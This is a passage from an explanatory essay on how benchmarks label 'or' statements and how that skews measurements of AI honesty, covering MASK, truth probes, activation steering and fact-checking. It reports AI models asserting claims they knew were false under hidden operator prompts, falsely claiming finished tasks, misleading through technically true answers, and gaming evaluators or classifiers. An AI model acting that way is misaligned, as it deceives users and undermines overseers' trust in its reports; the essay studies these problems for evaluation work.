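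Repeating the neutral question doesn't help if the wording of the prompt determines the reading. Noveck's French students accepted "or" far more readily in a question than in a statement. A test like MASK also uses both forms, since it finds the belief by asking questions and then looks for an assertion. A model that behaved like those students would pass the belief check every time, and the scoring would mark it as lying on every both-true item. Nobody has shown that current models behave like this.

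Ren and colleagues guard against a closely related mistake. They exclude pressure prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because such a prompt might change what the model believes, and the contradiction would then not be a lie. A prompt that changes how the model understands the proposition creates the same problem, but this rarely happens when the proposition is simple.

Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intent to be believed, so it would also clear the model in the factory example. However, their scoring doesn't check for intent. They build it into the scenarios instead. That is reasonable when the proposition has only one meaning, since a model is unlikely to contradict itself about mammoths by accident, but a contradiction is much weaker evidence of intent when the proposition is ambiguous.

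Two of the extra checks in the study would make an honest model whose reading shifts look more dishonest. In one, Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. A model that always answered the neutral questions inclusively but read one pressured sentence in ten as exclusive would be wrongly marked as lying on 10 percent of both-true items in a single run, and on 65 percent over ten runs.

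In the other, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true. Its admissions agreed with their scoring in 83.6 percent of cases, which is good support for the scoring of simple propositions. But if a follow-up question brings back the inclusive reading, the model in the factory example will label the draft correct and its own reply wrong, and so appear to admit to a lie it never told.

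A simple control would catch most of this. The tester could ask the question and request a verdict on the statement, both without pressure. If the answers already differ, pressure isn't the cause. The tester could also ask about March and June separately under pressure, because a model covering for the factory should deny at least one of the failures.

### Truth probes as lie detectors

Researchers want to catch lies without relying on a model's answers. EleutherAI, a research group, competed in a July 2026 contest among 19 teams to build the best lie detector for AI models. One approach raises an alarm when a truth probe indicates "true" but the model answers "false".

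Consider a model that reads "or" as exclusive and sincerely rejects the Paris–Tokyo sentence. Whether such a detector accuses it of lying depends on what the probe has picked up:

- If the probe tracks the model's verdict on the whole sentence, it indicates "false". This matches the answer, and there is no alarm.
- If it responds to whether the sentence contains a false claim, it indicates "true", because both claims about cities are correct. The alarm is false.
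- If its training data included many both-true items labelled "true", it may have learned to recognise sentences with two true parts. It again indicates "true", and the alarm is again false.

In the third case, more training data makes the detector worse. The pattern that best predicts the labels may not be the model's own opinion of the sentence, so the probe could reproduce the answer key's reading of "or" almost perfectly while the model reads the word differently. It therefore seems safer to train a probe on simple statements and keep compounds for testing. Even then, if the probe and the model's answer disagree on an item where both parts are true, that shouldn't count as a lie unless they also disagree about one of the parts.

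The same gap between a label and a belief appears when developers train the model itself. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that reports on the weather. Its developers can measure temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. They reward correct answers and hope the AI will also be honest about sunshine. An AI that reports its beliefs would earn full reward, but so would one that works out which answer the evaluators would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

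Developers can't see how a model understands "or", much as they can't see the sunshine. If they reward "true" on both-true items, they may teach it the inclusive reading. They may also teach it to answer "true" while it still takes the sentence to mean "exactly one". Its accuracy would be perfect either way, but in the second case it would be saying something it doesn't believe. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so it doesn't show how likely the second case is.

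Interventions on the activations raise a similar doubt. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) compared a model's activations under prompts designed to produce honest and dishonest behaviour, found the main direction in which they differed, and shifted the activations along it while the model answered MASK's prompts. They spread the shift over many layers and made it strongest in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 to 38.0, and six of the seven models did better with this method than with no shift or with a shift at a single layer. On simple propositions, a higher score means the model contradicts itself less. On both-true items, the score could also rise because the shift made the model more literal, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish this from greater honesty.

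### True statements that mislead

An evaluation can also mistake a dishonest model for an honest one, because a compound statement can be literally true and still deceive.

Suppose a shop has recalled both a heater and a kettle because they can catch fire. A customer who owns both asks the shop's AI assistant what the recall covers. The model knows the whole list but replies, "The heater or the kettle." That's true on the inclusive reading of "or." But the customer will probably conclude that only one of them is dangerous and that the model doesn't know which, and both conclusions are false. If she then finds a notice about the heater, she may keep using the kettle.

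MASK wouldn't count this as a lie. If the proposition is whether the shop recalled the kettle, the reply doesn't settle it, and the judge should record an evasion. In an online discussion of the benchmark, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats lies of omission as evasion, even though these, unlike an open refusal to answer, can manipulate what a user believes. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, evasive replies and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of each model's results, and the honesty score doesn't separate harmless evasions from misleading ones.

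Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between lying and misleading matters. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul defends the distinction, under which a liar must say something false, but she doubts that misleading is generally the lesser wrong. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks about peanuts, he truthfully says he didn't put any in. It would be absurd to think better of George because he chose his words carefully.

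Experiments on what ordinary people call a lie have given mixed results. In *Are False Implicatures Lies?* (2019), Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi gave participants stories in which a speaker says something true that suggests something false. Participants tended not to call this lying for most types of implicature, with exceptions that included suggestions that depend on number words. Alex Wiegmann and colleagues used other stories in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* and found many cases that people did call lies. People were more likely to call a statement a lie when they thought the speaker had committed more strongly to the suggestion.

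Commitment may help explain why the studies disagree. Someone who says "I had two beers" after drinking five has given a figure that the listener will hold them to. "The heater or the kettle" is easier to excuse, because the speaker could claim to have meant "at least one". People might therefore hesitate to call the shop assistant a liar, even though the customer would still be using a dangerous kettle, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

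### What benchmarks and developers ask for

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021, uses a literal standard. It has 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it doesn't assert anything false about the real world, so "I have no comment" is truthful. The benchmark scores informativeness separately. By this standard, "The heater or the kettle" is truthful as long as the grader reads "or" inclusively.

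The literal standard suits TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods. It also saves graders from guessing what an answer suggests, but it isn't a complete standard of honesty.

Developers now ask more of their models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It rules out lies and also false impressions that Claude intentionally creates with technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, says that by default models should not mislead users, and it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. The shop assistant would break both sets of rules if it chose its words to hide information from the customer. If it only worded its answer clumsily, the answer would be bad but not dishonest.

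Both companies' rules therefore depend on intention, so they are more lenient than an answer key towards a model with an unusual reading of "or". A model that sincerely rejects the Paris–Tokyo sentence isn't trying to mislead anyone. But the rules also require the model to anticipate how people will understand it. A model that always reads "or" inclusively would be logically correct but might regularly, if inadvertently, mislead customers.

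Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how far a score for contradictions can differ from a broader judgment of honesty. Anthropic attributes the model's lower score on MASK to cases where the system prompt, which an operator can write and the user may not see, steered it towards claims it had rejected elsewhere. For example, it wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning shows it knew the claims were false and went along partly because it considered the request "low-harm".

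A shifting interpretation of the words can't excuse these answers, but whether they were lies depends on how one understands the task. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and exempts things like persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up. A user who asks for a spoof article about the pyramids isn't deceived by it, but an unsuspecting user may be if an operator's hidden instructions make the model tell them the same thing. According to Scale Labs, 15 to 25 percent of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to take a position against its beliefs, as do about half of those in the disinformation category. For present models, misjudging whether a request calls for a sincere assertion seems a much bigger source of disputed lies than misreading "or".

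In the same system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in an automated audit of around 4,100 investigations. The audit separately measures deceiving users without being asked to, omitting facts that a user would clearly find important, and claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't been finished. The model made fewer false claims of completion than its predecessors and misrepresented its input less often. Its honesty rating therefore rose in this audit but fell on the other test. The measure of omissions could detect a case like the shop assistant's, and MASK has no equivalent measure.

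### When a valid conclusion misleads

Automated fact-checking can approve a trick like the shop assistant's. Some systems translate a claim into logical symbols and check whether it follows from facts in a trusted database. Chan and colleagues argue that a claim can pass this check and still mislead. In their main example, the database contains one fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10 percent. The table shows five statements that a system can logically derive from this fact, which is labeled A.

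| Logical step | Derived claim | What people would add |
|---|---|---|
| from A to "A or B" | Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will rise. | Tariffs for other countries may rise. |
| from A to "A and A" | Tariffs for France will rise, and tariffs for France will rise. | They will rise twice. |
| from A to "if B, then A" | If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will rise. | If interest rates fall, tariffs won't rise. |
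| from A to "if not A, then B" | If tariffs for France don't rise, French goods will flood the market. | If tariffs rise, French goods won't flood it. |
| from A to "possibly A" | Tariffs for France may rise. | They may not rise. |

No sensible person would derive the second or fourth claim on purpose. Chan and colleagues explain that they are worried about a system certifying such a claim when somebody else makes it, not about the system inventing one.

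The "or" example relies on people inferring that each part is a real possibility, and the "not both" inference plays no role. If "tariffs for other countries may rise" means only that the database doesn't rule it out, then people are right to infer it, because the database contains a single fact, about France. The example would work better if the database also recorded that no other European tariff will change. The "or" claim would still follow from the French tariff, but what people infer from it would be plainly false.

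Chan and colleagues propose a remedy that they call claim expansion. A language model lists the further conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim. The logical system checks each of them, and the claim's score is the proportion that pass. For the tariff claim, the list might be:

- At least one European country faces a tariff rise. (passes)
- France may face one. (passes)
- Other countries may face one. (fails)
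- The speaker doesn't know which countries face one. (fails)

The claim would score 0.5, which is an improvement because a fact-checker that looked only at logic would have approved it outright. This approach also makes good use of models' habit of inferring what a writer implies but doesn't state. Models learn this habit from human writing, and logic tests often treat it as a source of errors.

But the score is easy to distort. If the model adds 16 harmless conclusions to the list, the same two failures produce a score of 0.9. Chan and colleagues discuss discarding or discounting conclusions that the model isn't confident about, but the ones it is confident about may be trivial. A system would need to weigh each conclusion by how likely people are to draw it and how much harm it would do if false. Chan and colleagues offer the idea as a direction for research and don't report a test of it.

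They also warn that training models to conform strictly to formal logic, either by rewarding logical consistency or by using only examples that follow its rules, might weaken the sensitivity that claim expansion needs. This is plausible, but they give no experiment in which such training had that effect. However, Goldberg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grammar ratings changed with the standard named in the prompt, which suggests that one model can keep several standards available. The risk is probably greatest when the training never indicates which standard applies. A model could then learn that "The heater or the kettle" is a good answer whenever at least one of them is on the list.

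Chan and colleagues answer three objections, and their replies are not equally convincing.

One objection is that a fact-checker could keep the logical test and add another requirement. The reply is that this would reject too much, because many acceptable inferences are logically invalid. If a database states that the US central bank may raise interest rates by half a point, people reasonably conclude that it may not, but a system that requires inferences to be logically valid would reject that conclusion.

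This reply also causes trouble for claim expansion. Suppose the system checks the claim that the bank may raise rates, which is in the database word for word. The language model lists "the bank may not raise rates" as something people would infer. The system can't derive this logically from the database, so it lowers the score of an accurate claim. A graded score does less damage than outright rejection, but the proposal still uses formal logic to judge informal inferences. Checking whether the database contradicts an inference, instead of whether it proves it, would avoid this penalty, but would also let through inferences that the database neither proves nor contradicts.

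Another objection is that people who spread misinformation don't bother with logical compounds, because a blunt falsehood works better. Chan and colleagues reply that automated systems could learn to produce compounds that get past logical filters. They don't show this happening, but the incentive exists, and honesty tests could create it too. If developers trained a model to score well on a test that penalises only outright contradictions, the model could raise its score by becoming more honest or by becoming evasive, because "the heater or the kettle" would score as well as a full and honest answer.

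The last objection is that the system could show users its derivation and let them judge for themselves. Chan and colleagues doubt that users would read derivations or notice what is misleading about them, especially when there are many claims to check. This seems too pessimistic for the tariff claim. The derivation is a single step from "France" to "France or some other European countries", and a reader who saw the original fact next to the claim would spot the problem immediately. Their doubt is more persuasive for long derivations, and for users who have another language model do the checking, because that model would need to understand ordinary speech in a way the logical system did not.

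## How should a benchmark assign truth labels to compound statements?

A benchmark of compound statements needs a rule for labelling them, and the choice of rule alone can determine which model ranks first. The main options are to tell the model what "or" means, reword the sentence, drop items whose parts are both true, take a majority vote of human readers, keep the full distribution of human answers, or compare each model's answer with its own judgments of the parts.

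Suppose a test has 100 statements of the form "A or B", with 25 for each row of the truth table. Three imaginary models take it, and all three know every fact:

- Model X always reads "or" as exclusive and never slips.
- Model Y reads "or" as inclusive but gives the wrong answer to a quarter of the items, at random.
- Model Z always reads "or" as "and".

The table gives the percentage of items each model gets right if the answer key uses the inclusive reading.

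| Items (25 of each) | Label | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both parts true | true | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| only A true | true | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| only B true | true | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| neither part true | false | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| all 100 items | | **75** | **75** | **50** |

X and Y tie, although X applied its reading perfectly and Y is unreliable on every kind of item.

Switching to exclusive labels changes only the first row. X now scores 100. Y answers "true" to three quarters of the both-true items, and those answers are now wrong, so it gets 6.25 of those 25 items right and 56.25 of the other 75, for a total of 62.5. Z gets only the 25 items with no true part right, so it scores 25.

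The example exaggerates the problem because both parts are true in a quarter of its items, but in only about 8.6 percent of Marks and Tegmark's city pairs.

### Saying which "or" is meant

A tester can keep the classical labels and add a line to the prompt, such as "Count 'A or B' as true if at least one part is true, including when both are." If the models follow it, X and Z both score 100 and Y stays at 75. This suits a test of logic well, because the models that can apply a stated rule score higher than the one that can't.

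A benchmark's definition of truth has to mention "or" specifically. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried a prompt with a general instruction to interpret each claim literally, but that wouldn't settle whether an "or" statement is true when both of its parts are true. On Grice's account, the literal meaning of "or" is inclusive, which makes the statement true. If a silent "only" can be part of the grammar, however, the exclusive reading is just as literal, and it makes the statement false.

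The drawback of defining "or" is that the test no longer shows how the model reads the word without a definition, which is how it will usually appear. A model that ignores the definition will also look illogical when its real fault is not following instructions. Running the items both with and without the definition mostly solves these problems. X's score would rise from 75 to 100 and Y's would stay the same, so the tester would learn something about both their reading and their reliability. It's also worth varying whether the model reasons before answering. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) concludes that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally, so the same model might need the definition in one mode and not in the other.

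Defining "or" in the prompt is less useful for truth probes, since researchers often give the model only the statement. When Marks and Tegmark plotted their models' activations, they deliberately left out any prompt that might have led the models to consider whether the statements were true. When there is no prompt, the clarification has to go into the statement itself, as "or both" or "but not both".

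With "or both", X scores 100 and Y scores 75. Z stays at 50 unless the extra words correct its reading. With "but not both", the both-true items become false, and X and Y again score 100 and 75. Z interprets every statement as a contradiction ("A and B, but not both"), so it always answers "false" and scores 50. A stricter test would use both versions of every item and give credit only when the model answers both correctly. X would get credit for all 100 pairs, Y for about 56 (because $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$) and Z for 50. A model that answers "true" whenever it sees "both" would also get credit for 50 pairs, but for none of the both-true items.

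Rewording makes the sentences longer, which can weaken the truth signal in a model's activations. It also doesn't guarantee agreement, since some of Baratgin and colleagues' students departed from the classical truth table even when "(or both)" was added. And people seldom write "or both", so the results apply less well to ordinary sentences. That last drawback matters little in a test of geography or logic, which isn't about the word "or".

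### Dropping the disputed items

The tester can avoid taking a side in the argument about "or" by dropping the both-true items, as five of the six topics in Bürger and colleagues' collection already do. Of the 75 items left, X gets all of them right, Y gets 56.25 (75 percent) and Z gets 25 (33 percent). The tester does need to rebalance these items, since 50 of them are true and a model that always answers "true" would score 67 percent.

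But the dropped items can be the ones that matter most. A nurse who asks an AI system whether a patient is allergic to penicillin or latex needs to hear "yes" if the patient is allergic to both. A test without both-true items would never catch a system that answers "no" in that case. It's better to move such items into a separate set and report its score separately. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which is about subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, does this with the items its annotators disagreed on.

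Dropping disputed items works less well for "if". Nearly everyone accepts the classical labels when the "if" part is true, but in a benchmark that keeps only those items, "if A, then C" is true exactly when C is true. A model could then get full marks without reading the "if" part.

Testers often don't know in advance which items people will dispute, so they filter items by whether annotators disagree. This can affect a large share of a dataset. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) had two people label each of the 20,000 GPT-3-generated statements in CommonClaim as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The two agreed on 60.5 percent of statements. On 27.7 percent, one chose "true" or "false" and the other "neither", and on 11.7 percent, one chose "true" and the other "false".

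Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements that both people had called true or both had called false. They then removed surplus true statements to balance the set, which left 4,450. If they kept every statement that both people had called false, there were about 2,225 of those. Casper and colleagues had counted about 4,400 statements as false, so the filter removed roughly half of them because one person had voted "neither". By the same arithmetic, it removed only a little over a quarter of the statements that Casper and colleagues had counted as true.

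Some doubtful statements also remained, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable," which was labeled true though a cook might disagree. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that some of the remaining statements are ambiguous.

Two annotators are too few to find both-true items this way. Suppose 60 percent of people accept such an item. Two people chosen at random will both accept it with probability 0.36 and both reject it with probability 0.16. Of the 25 both-true items in the example, about 13 would survive the filter, nine labeled "true" and four labeled "false". The dataset would then contain contradictory labels for the same kind of sentence, even though both annotators agreed on each label.

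### Taking a vote

Majority-vote labels match ordinary usage well when nearly everybody agrees, but when people are closely divided, a small shift in opinion can change the scores. If 60 percent of people accept the both-true items, the majority label is "true" and the scores are the same as with inclusive labels (75, 75 and 50). If 40 percent accept them, the label is "false" and the scores are 100, 62.5 and 25. X's score can therefore jump by 25 points when acceptance moves from just above half to just below it, and the acceptance rates in the human experiments fall both above and below 50 percent.

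With a small panel, the label depends partly on who is chosen. If five people vote on each item and 60 percent of the population would accept it, a majority will vote "true" with probability 0.68. With a new panel for each item, about 17 of the 25 items would be labeled "true" and eight "false". If the same five people vote on all 25 and each sticks to one reading, the labels will be consistent, but there is a 32 percent chance that they will all be "false".

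Published labels sometimes change when researchers collect new judgments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new judgments for each item in a dataset that had one original label per item. Annotators decided whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. The new majority agreed with 83 percent of the original "contradiction" labels, 69 percent of the "entailment" labels and 71 percent of the "neutral" labels. A single annotator's label can therefore be unreliable, and larger panels should do better.

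More votes help only if the disagreement is noise around a single right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether it is. They took pairs of sentences from five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable participants, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

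If people were only making random errors, the judgments of a pair should form one cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve to most of the judgments, then a mixture that could use several curves, and checked which better predicted ten judgments they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. But 20 percent of pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and these extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back judgments. Asking more people the same question about those pairs would only have measured the split more precisely.

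More context didn't make people agree more, either. In a follow-up study, participants judged a pair of words, the same words in sentences, or the sentences with a paragraph of context. The variance of their judgments rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this exploratory, because a paragraph also takes more effort to read. Still, it suggests that adding a short story around a sentence may not settle how people read "or".

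### Different readings or mistakes?

Disagreement can also come from carelessness, and a benchmark shouldn't preserve that. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to tell the two apart. They write the label that annotator $i$ considers correct for item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation that people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable departure from it. Difficult items, an annotator's general habits and momentary lapses can then make the recorded label differ from $\mu_{ij}$.

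Chew and colleagues applied this to 500 items from a dataset in which four annotators explained their labels and, two months later, judged the labels and explanations again without being told whose they were. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. A tester who relied on the consensus would have counted as errors many labels that the annotators stood by. The second result is harder to dismiss than the first, which is partly circular because they used the pattern of annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

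The same approach would work for "or". If people reject a both-true item one day and accept it another, the tester can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out. If the same people reject such items every time, and approve of each other's reasons, they read "or" differently from people who accept them. The consistent answers in Evans and Newstead's experiment suggest that readings are stable, so a majority vote on both-true items mostly hides a real difference between readers.

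*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that annotators' disagreements often reflect several legitimate interpretations of ambiguous language, and there is some evidence that models learn from these disagreements. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments that leave something unsaid. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8 percent of these arguments, while a model trained on the spread of annotators' votes found 70.6 percent. The models also had different training objectives, so the spread of votes may not explain the whole difference.

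### Keeping the whole spread of answers

A soft label records the share of people who accept an item instead of a single verdict. If $q_i$ is that share and $a_i$ is 1 when the model answers "true" and 0 when it answers "false", the model's score over $N$ items is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[q_i a_i + (1-q_i)(1-a_i)\right].$$

This is the accuracy one gets from the expected counts of right and wrong answers in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection. Suppose that 60 percent of people accept the both-true items and everyone agrees about the rest:

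- X rejects the 25 both-true items and earns 0.4 for each, which makes 10. With the other 75, it scores **85**.
- Y accepts three quarters of the both-true items, so it earns $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55$ for each on average, or 13.75 in total. With 56.25 from the rest, it scores **70**.
- Z accepts the both-true items and earns 15. With the 25 items that have no true part, it scores **40**.

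This ranking seems fair, but the formula doesn't reward a model for matching the spread of human answers. A perfect inclusive reader would score 90, the maximum. A model that answered "true" to both-true items 60 percent of the time, as people do, would earn only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ for each and score 88.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend a measure that does reward matching, cross-entropy. If the model gives "true" a probability of $p$, its penalty for the item is

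$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. With $q = 0.6$, a model that says 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.67, and a model that says 0.99 gets 1.85. Yet the second model could be behaving exactly like a competent person who always reads "or" inclusively. The spread describes a population, and it isn't clear why a single model should imitate a population.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the related criticism that soft metrics measure how well a model matches the human distribution, not how good its decisions are. A tester could address this by using the distribution only to decide which answers are defensible, for example by accepting any answer that at least a fifth of people give. In the example, X would then score 100, Y 81.25 and Z 50. The cut-off is arbitrary, but the tester can publish it and show how the scores change with a different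 one.

Collecting enough human answers is expensive, and models aren't yet a reliable substitute. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises earlier work that found the spread of models' labels only partly matches the spread of people's, and that the match varies by model.

A benchmark can also avoid forcing a verdict by adding a third label. Casper and colleagues added "neither" to CommonClaim after seeing how many of GPT-3's statements were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. They were training a second model to write prompts that would elicit falsehoods from GPT-3, using a classifier to recognise the falsehoods. When the classifier had only the labels "true" and "false", the second model learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled false. A third label provides a separate category for such nonsense. For both-true items, though, "kinda right" fits people's judgments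 better than "neither". And if "neither" covers obscurity, opinion and awkward wording, the tester can't tell from the label which problem a statement has.

Testers who can't afford a large panel can give each item two labels, one for the logical reading and one for the pragmatic reading. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) does this for "or" and several other words. In its test, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

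| First sentence | Second sentence | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | not both A and B | neither | follows |
| A or B | A and B | neither | contradicts |
| A and B | A or B | follows | contradicts |

Half the items were controls on which logic and pragmatics agree, such as "A and B" followed by "neither A nor B". BERT, an early language model from Google, got the controls right, but its answers on "or" matched neither the logical nor the pragmatic column. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, as model Z does. A tester who used only one column might have wrongly concluded that BERT preferred the other reading. BERT is long out of date, but the design would work just as well with current models.

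### Comparing a model with its own judgments

The remaining rule needs no outside answer key. The tester asks the model about A and B separately, works out the truth value "A or B" would have if those answers were right, and compares it with the model's answer for the compound. This separates errors about A and B from errors in combining them.

The tester still needs a reading of "or" to combine the answers, and can try all three. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model's answer to the compound matches the result of applying each reading to its own judgments. It also includes a model that answers "false" to every compound.

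| | Inclusive | Exclusive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75 | **100** | 25 |
| Y | **75** | 62.5 | 50 |
| Z | 50 | 25 | **100** |
| always "false" | 25 | 50 | **75** |

A tester can identify X and Z at once from the table. But if the tester gave each model its best score across the readings, Z would tie with X, and a model that ignores the sentences would tie with Y. A tester should therefore decide beforehand which readings are acceptable. For a plain English statement, it would be hard to defend including "and" among them.

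A model can also be consistent but wrong. One that gets every city's location wrong could score 100 here, so the tester should also report its accuracy on the single statements. A model's answers about the parts can change from one prompt to the next. MASK asks three times, which helps but requires more queries.

### Can a model do the grading?

If the model may answer only "true" or "false", a simple program can score the test. Free replies such as "No, it failed both times" need interpretation, and testers increasingly use another language model for this. That grader has to recognize that the tested model rejected the compound statement but accepted both of its parts.

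Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models both as speakers, which had to produce an appropriate expression, and as listeners, which had to judge one. One of their three tasks involves the choice between a weaker and a stronger expression, as when someone says "a sun" where "the sun" would be right. They didn't test "or", but saying "or" where "and" would be right is a similar choice.

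Many of the models did better as listeners than as speakers, which is encouraging for grading. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always chose the right expression as speakers, judged only 86 and 82 percent of the sentences correctly as listeners, so a model that uses "or" well might still be a mediocre judge of how others use it. M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for grading, got 80 percent on the listening task and 43 percent on a task with two possible answers, judging whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

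GPT-5 scored 100 percent as a judge of conclusions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5 percent because most of its answers didn't follow the required format. Newer models probably do better, but Sieker and Zarrieß's advice to check a grader separately on each task still seems sound.

The wording of the grader's question can also change the verdict. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether an answer was truthful and, separately, whether it was not truthful. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.6 percent of the answers, GPT-4o on 8.5 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 23.7 percent. OpenAI's models tended to answer "no" to both questions, and the Llama models tended to answer "yes". An error rate of 5 or 6 percent is nearly as large as the share of city-pair items in which both parts are true.

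*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.84 on a test of instruction-following to below zero on some safety datasets. A model that agrees with humans on one kind of judgment may not agree with them on another, so a model used to grade statements containing "or" needs to be tested against human graders on such statements.

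The tester can ask the grader to record the reply's claims about A, about B and about the whole sentence, rather than judge whether the reply is true or honest. A program then applies the labelling rule, so the grader never has to decide what "or" means, and the tester can change the rule later without grading everything again.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose of the test | Suitable rule | Scores of X, Y and Z |
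|---|---|---|
| Logic | define "or" or reword the sentence, and keep all four rows | 100, 75, and 50 to 100 |
| Factual knowledge | use single statements, or drop both-true items | 100, 75 and 33 with both-true items dropped |
| Lies | compare the model with its own judgments of the parts | depends on the reading |
| Misleading answers | ask people what they conclude | truth labels don't measure this |

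Single statements are clearly better for measuring factual knowledge. All three models know every fact, so they would all score 100 on single statements. Z's score of 33 on compound statements does not measure its knowledge of geography.

The tester should look for lies by checking for a contradiction about one of the parts of a compound statement. X, Y and Z all answer honestly about Paris and Tokyo, even if they treat the compound statement strangely.

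A benchmark meant to protect readers should test how they would act on a reply. If a shop has recalled both a heater and a kettle, the reply "The heater or the kettle" is true under inclusive labels, and a panel might well agree. The tester should show people the reply and ask which appliances they would stop using. The share who would keep using a dangerous one measures the harm directly. Claim expansion tries to predict such conclusions with a model, but its predictions would need checking against people's actual answers. A soft label is useful because a reply that misleads 30 percent of customers is a serious problem, even though a majority vote would pass it.

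### What to report

A benchmark that includes compound statements should report:

- the exact wording of the items, the instructions and the answer options, and whether the model reasoned before answering
- which reading of each connective the labels follow, and whether the instructions say so
- the number of items in each row of the truth table, and each model's score for each row
- how often each model answered "true"
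- each model's accuracy on the single statements that make up the compounds
- how many people labelled each item, what they saw, and how their answers were divided
- how many items the testers removed, why, and how the scores change when they put them back
- for any alleged lie, whether the model also contradicted itself about one of the parts, and whether it did so without pressure
- for a model used as a grader, how often it agreed with people on a sample that included both-true items
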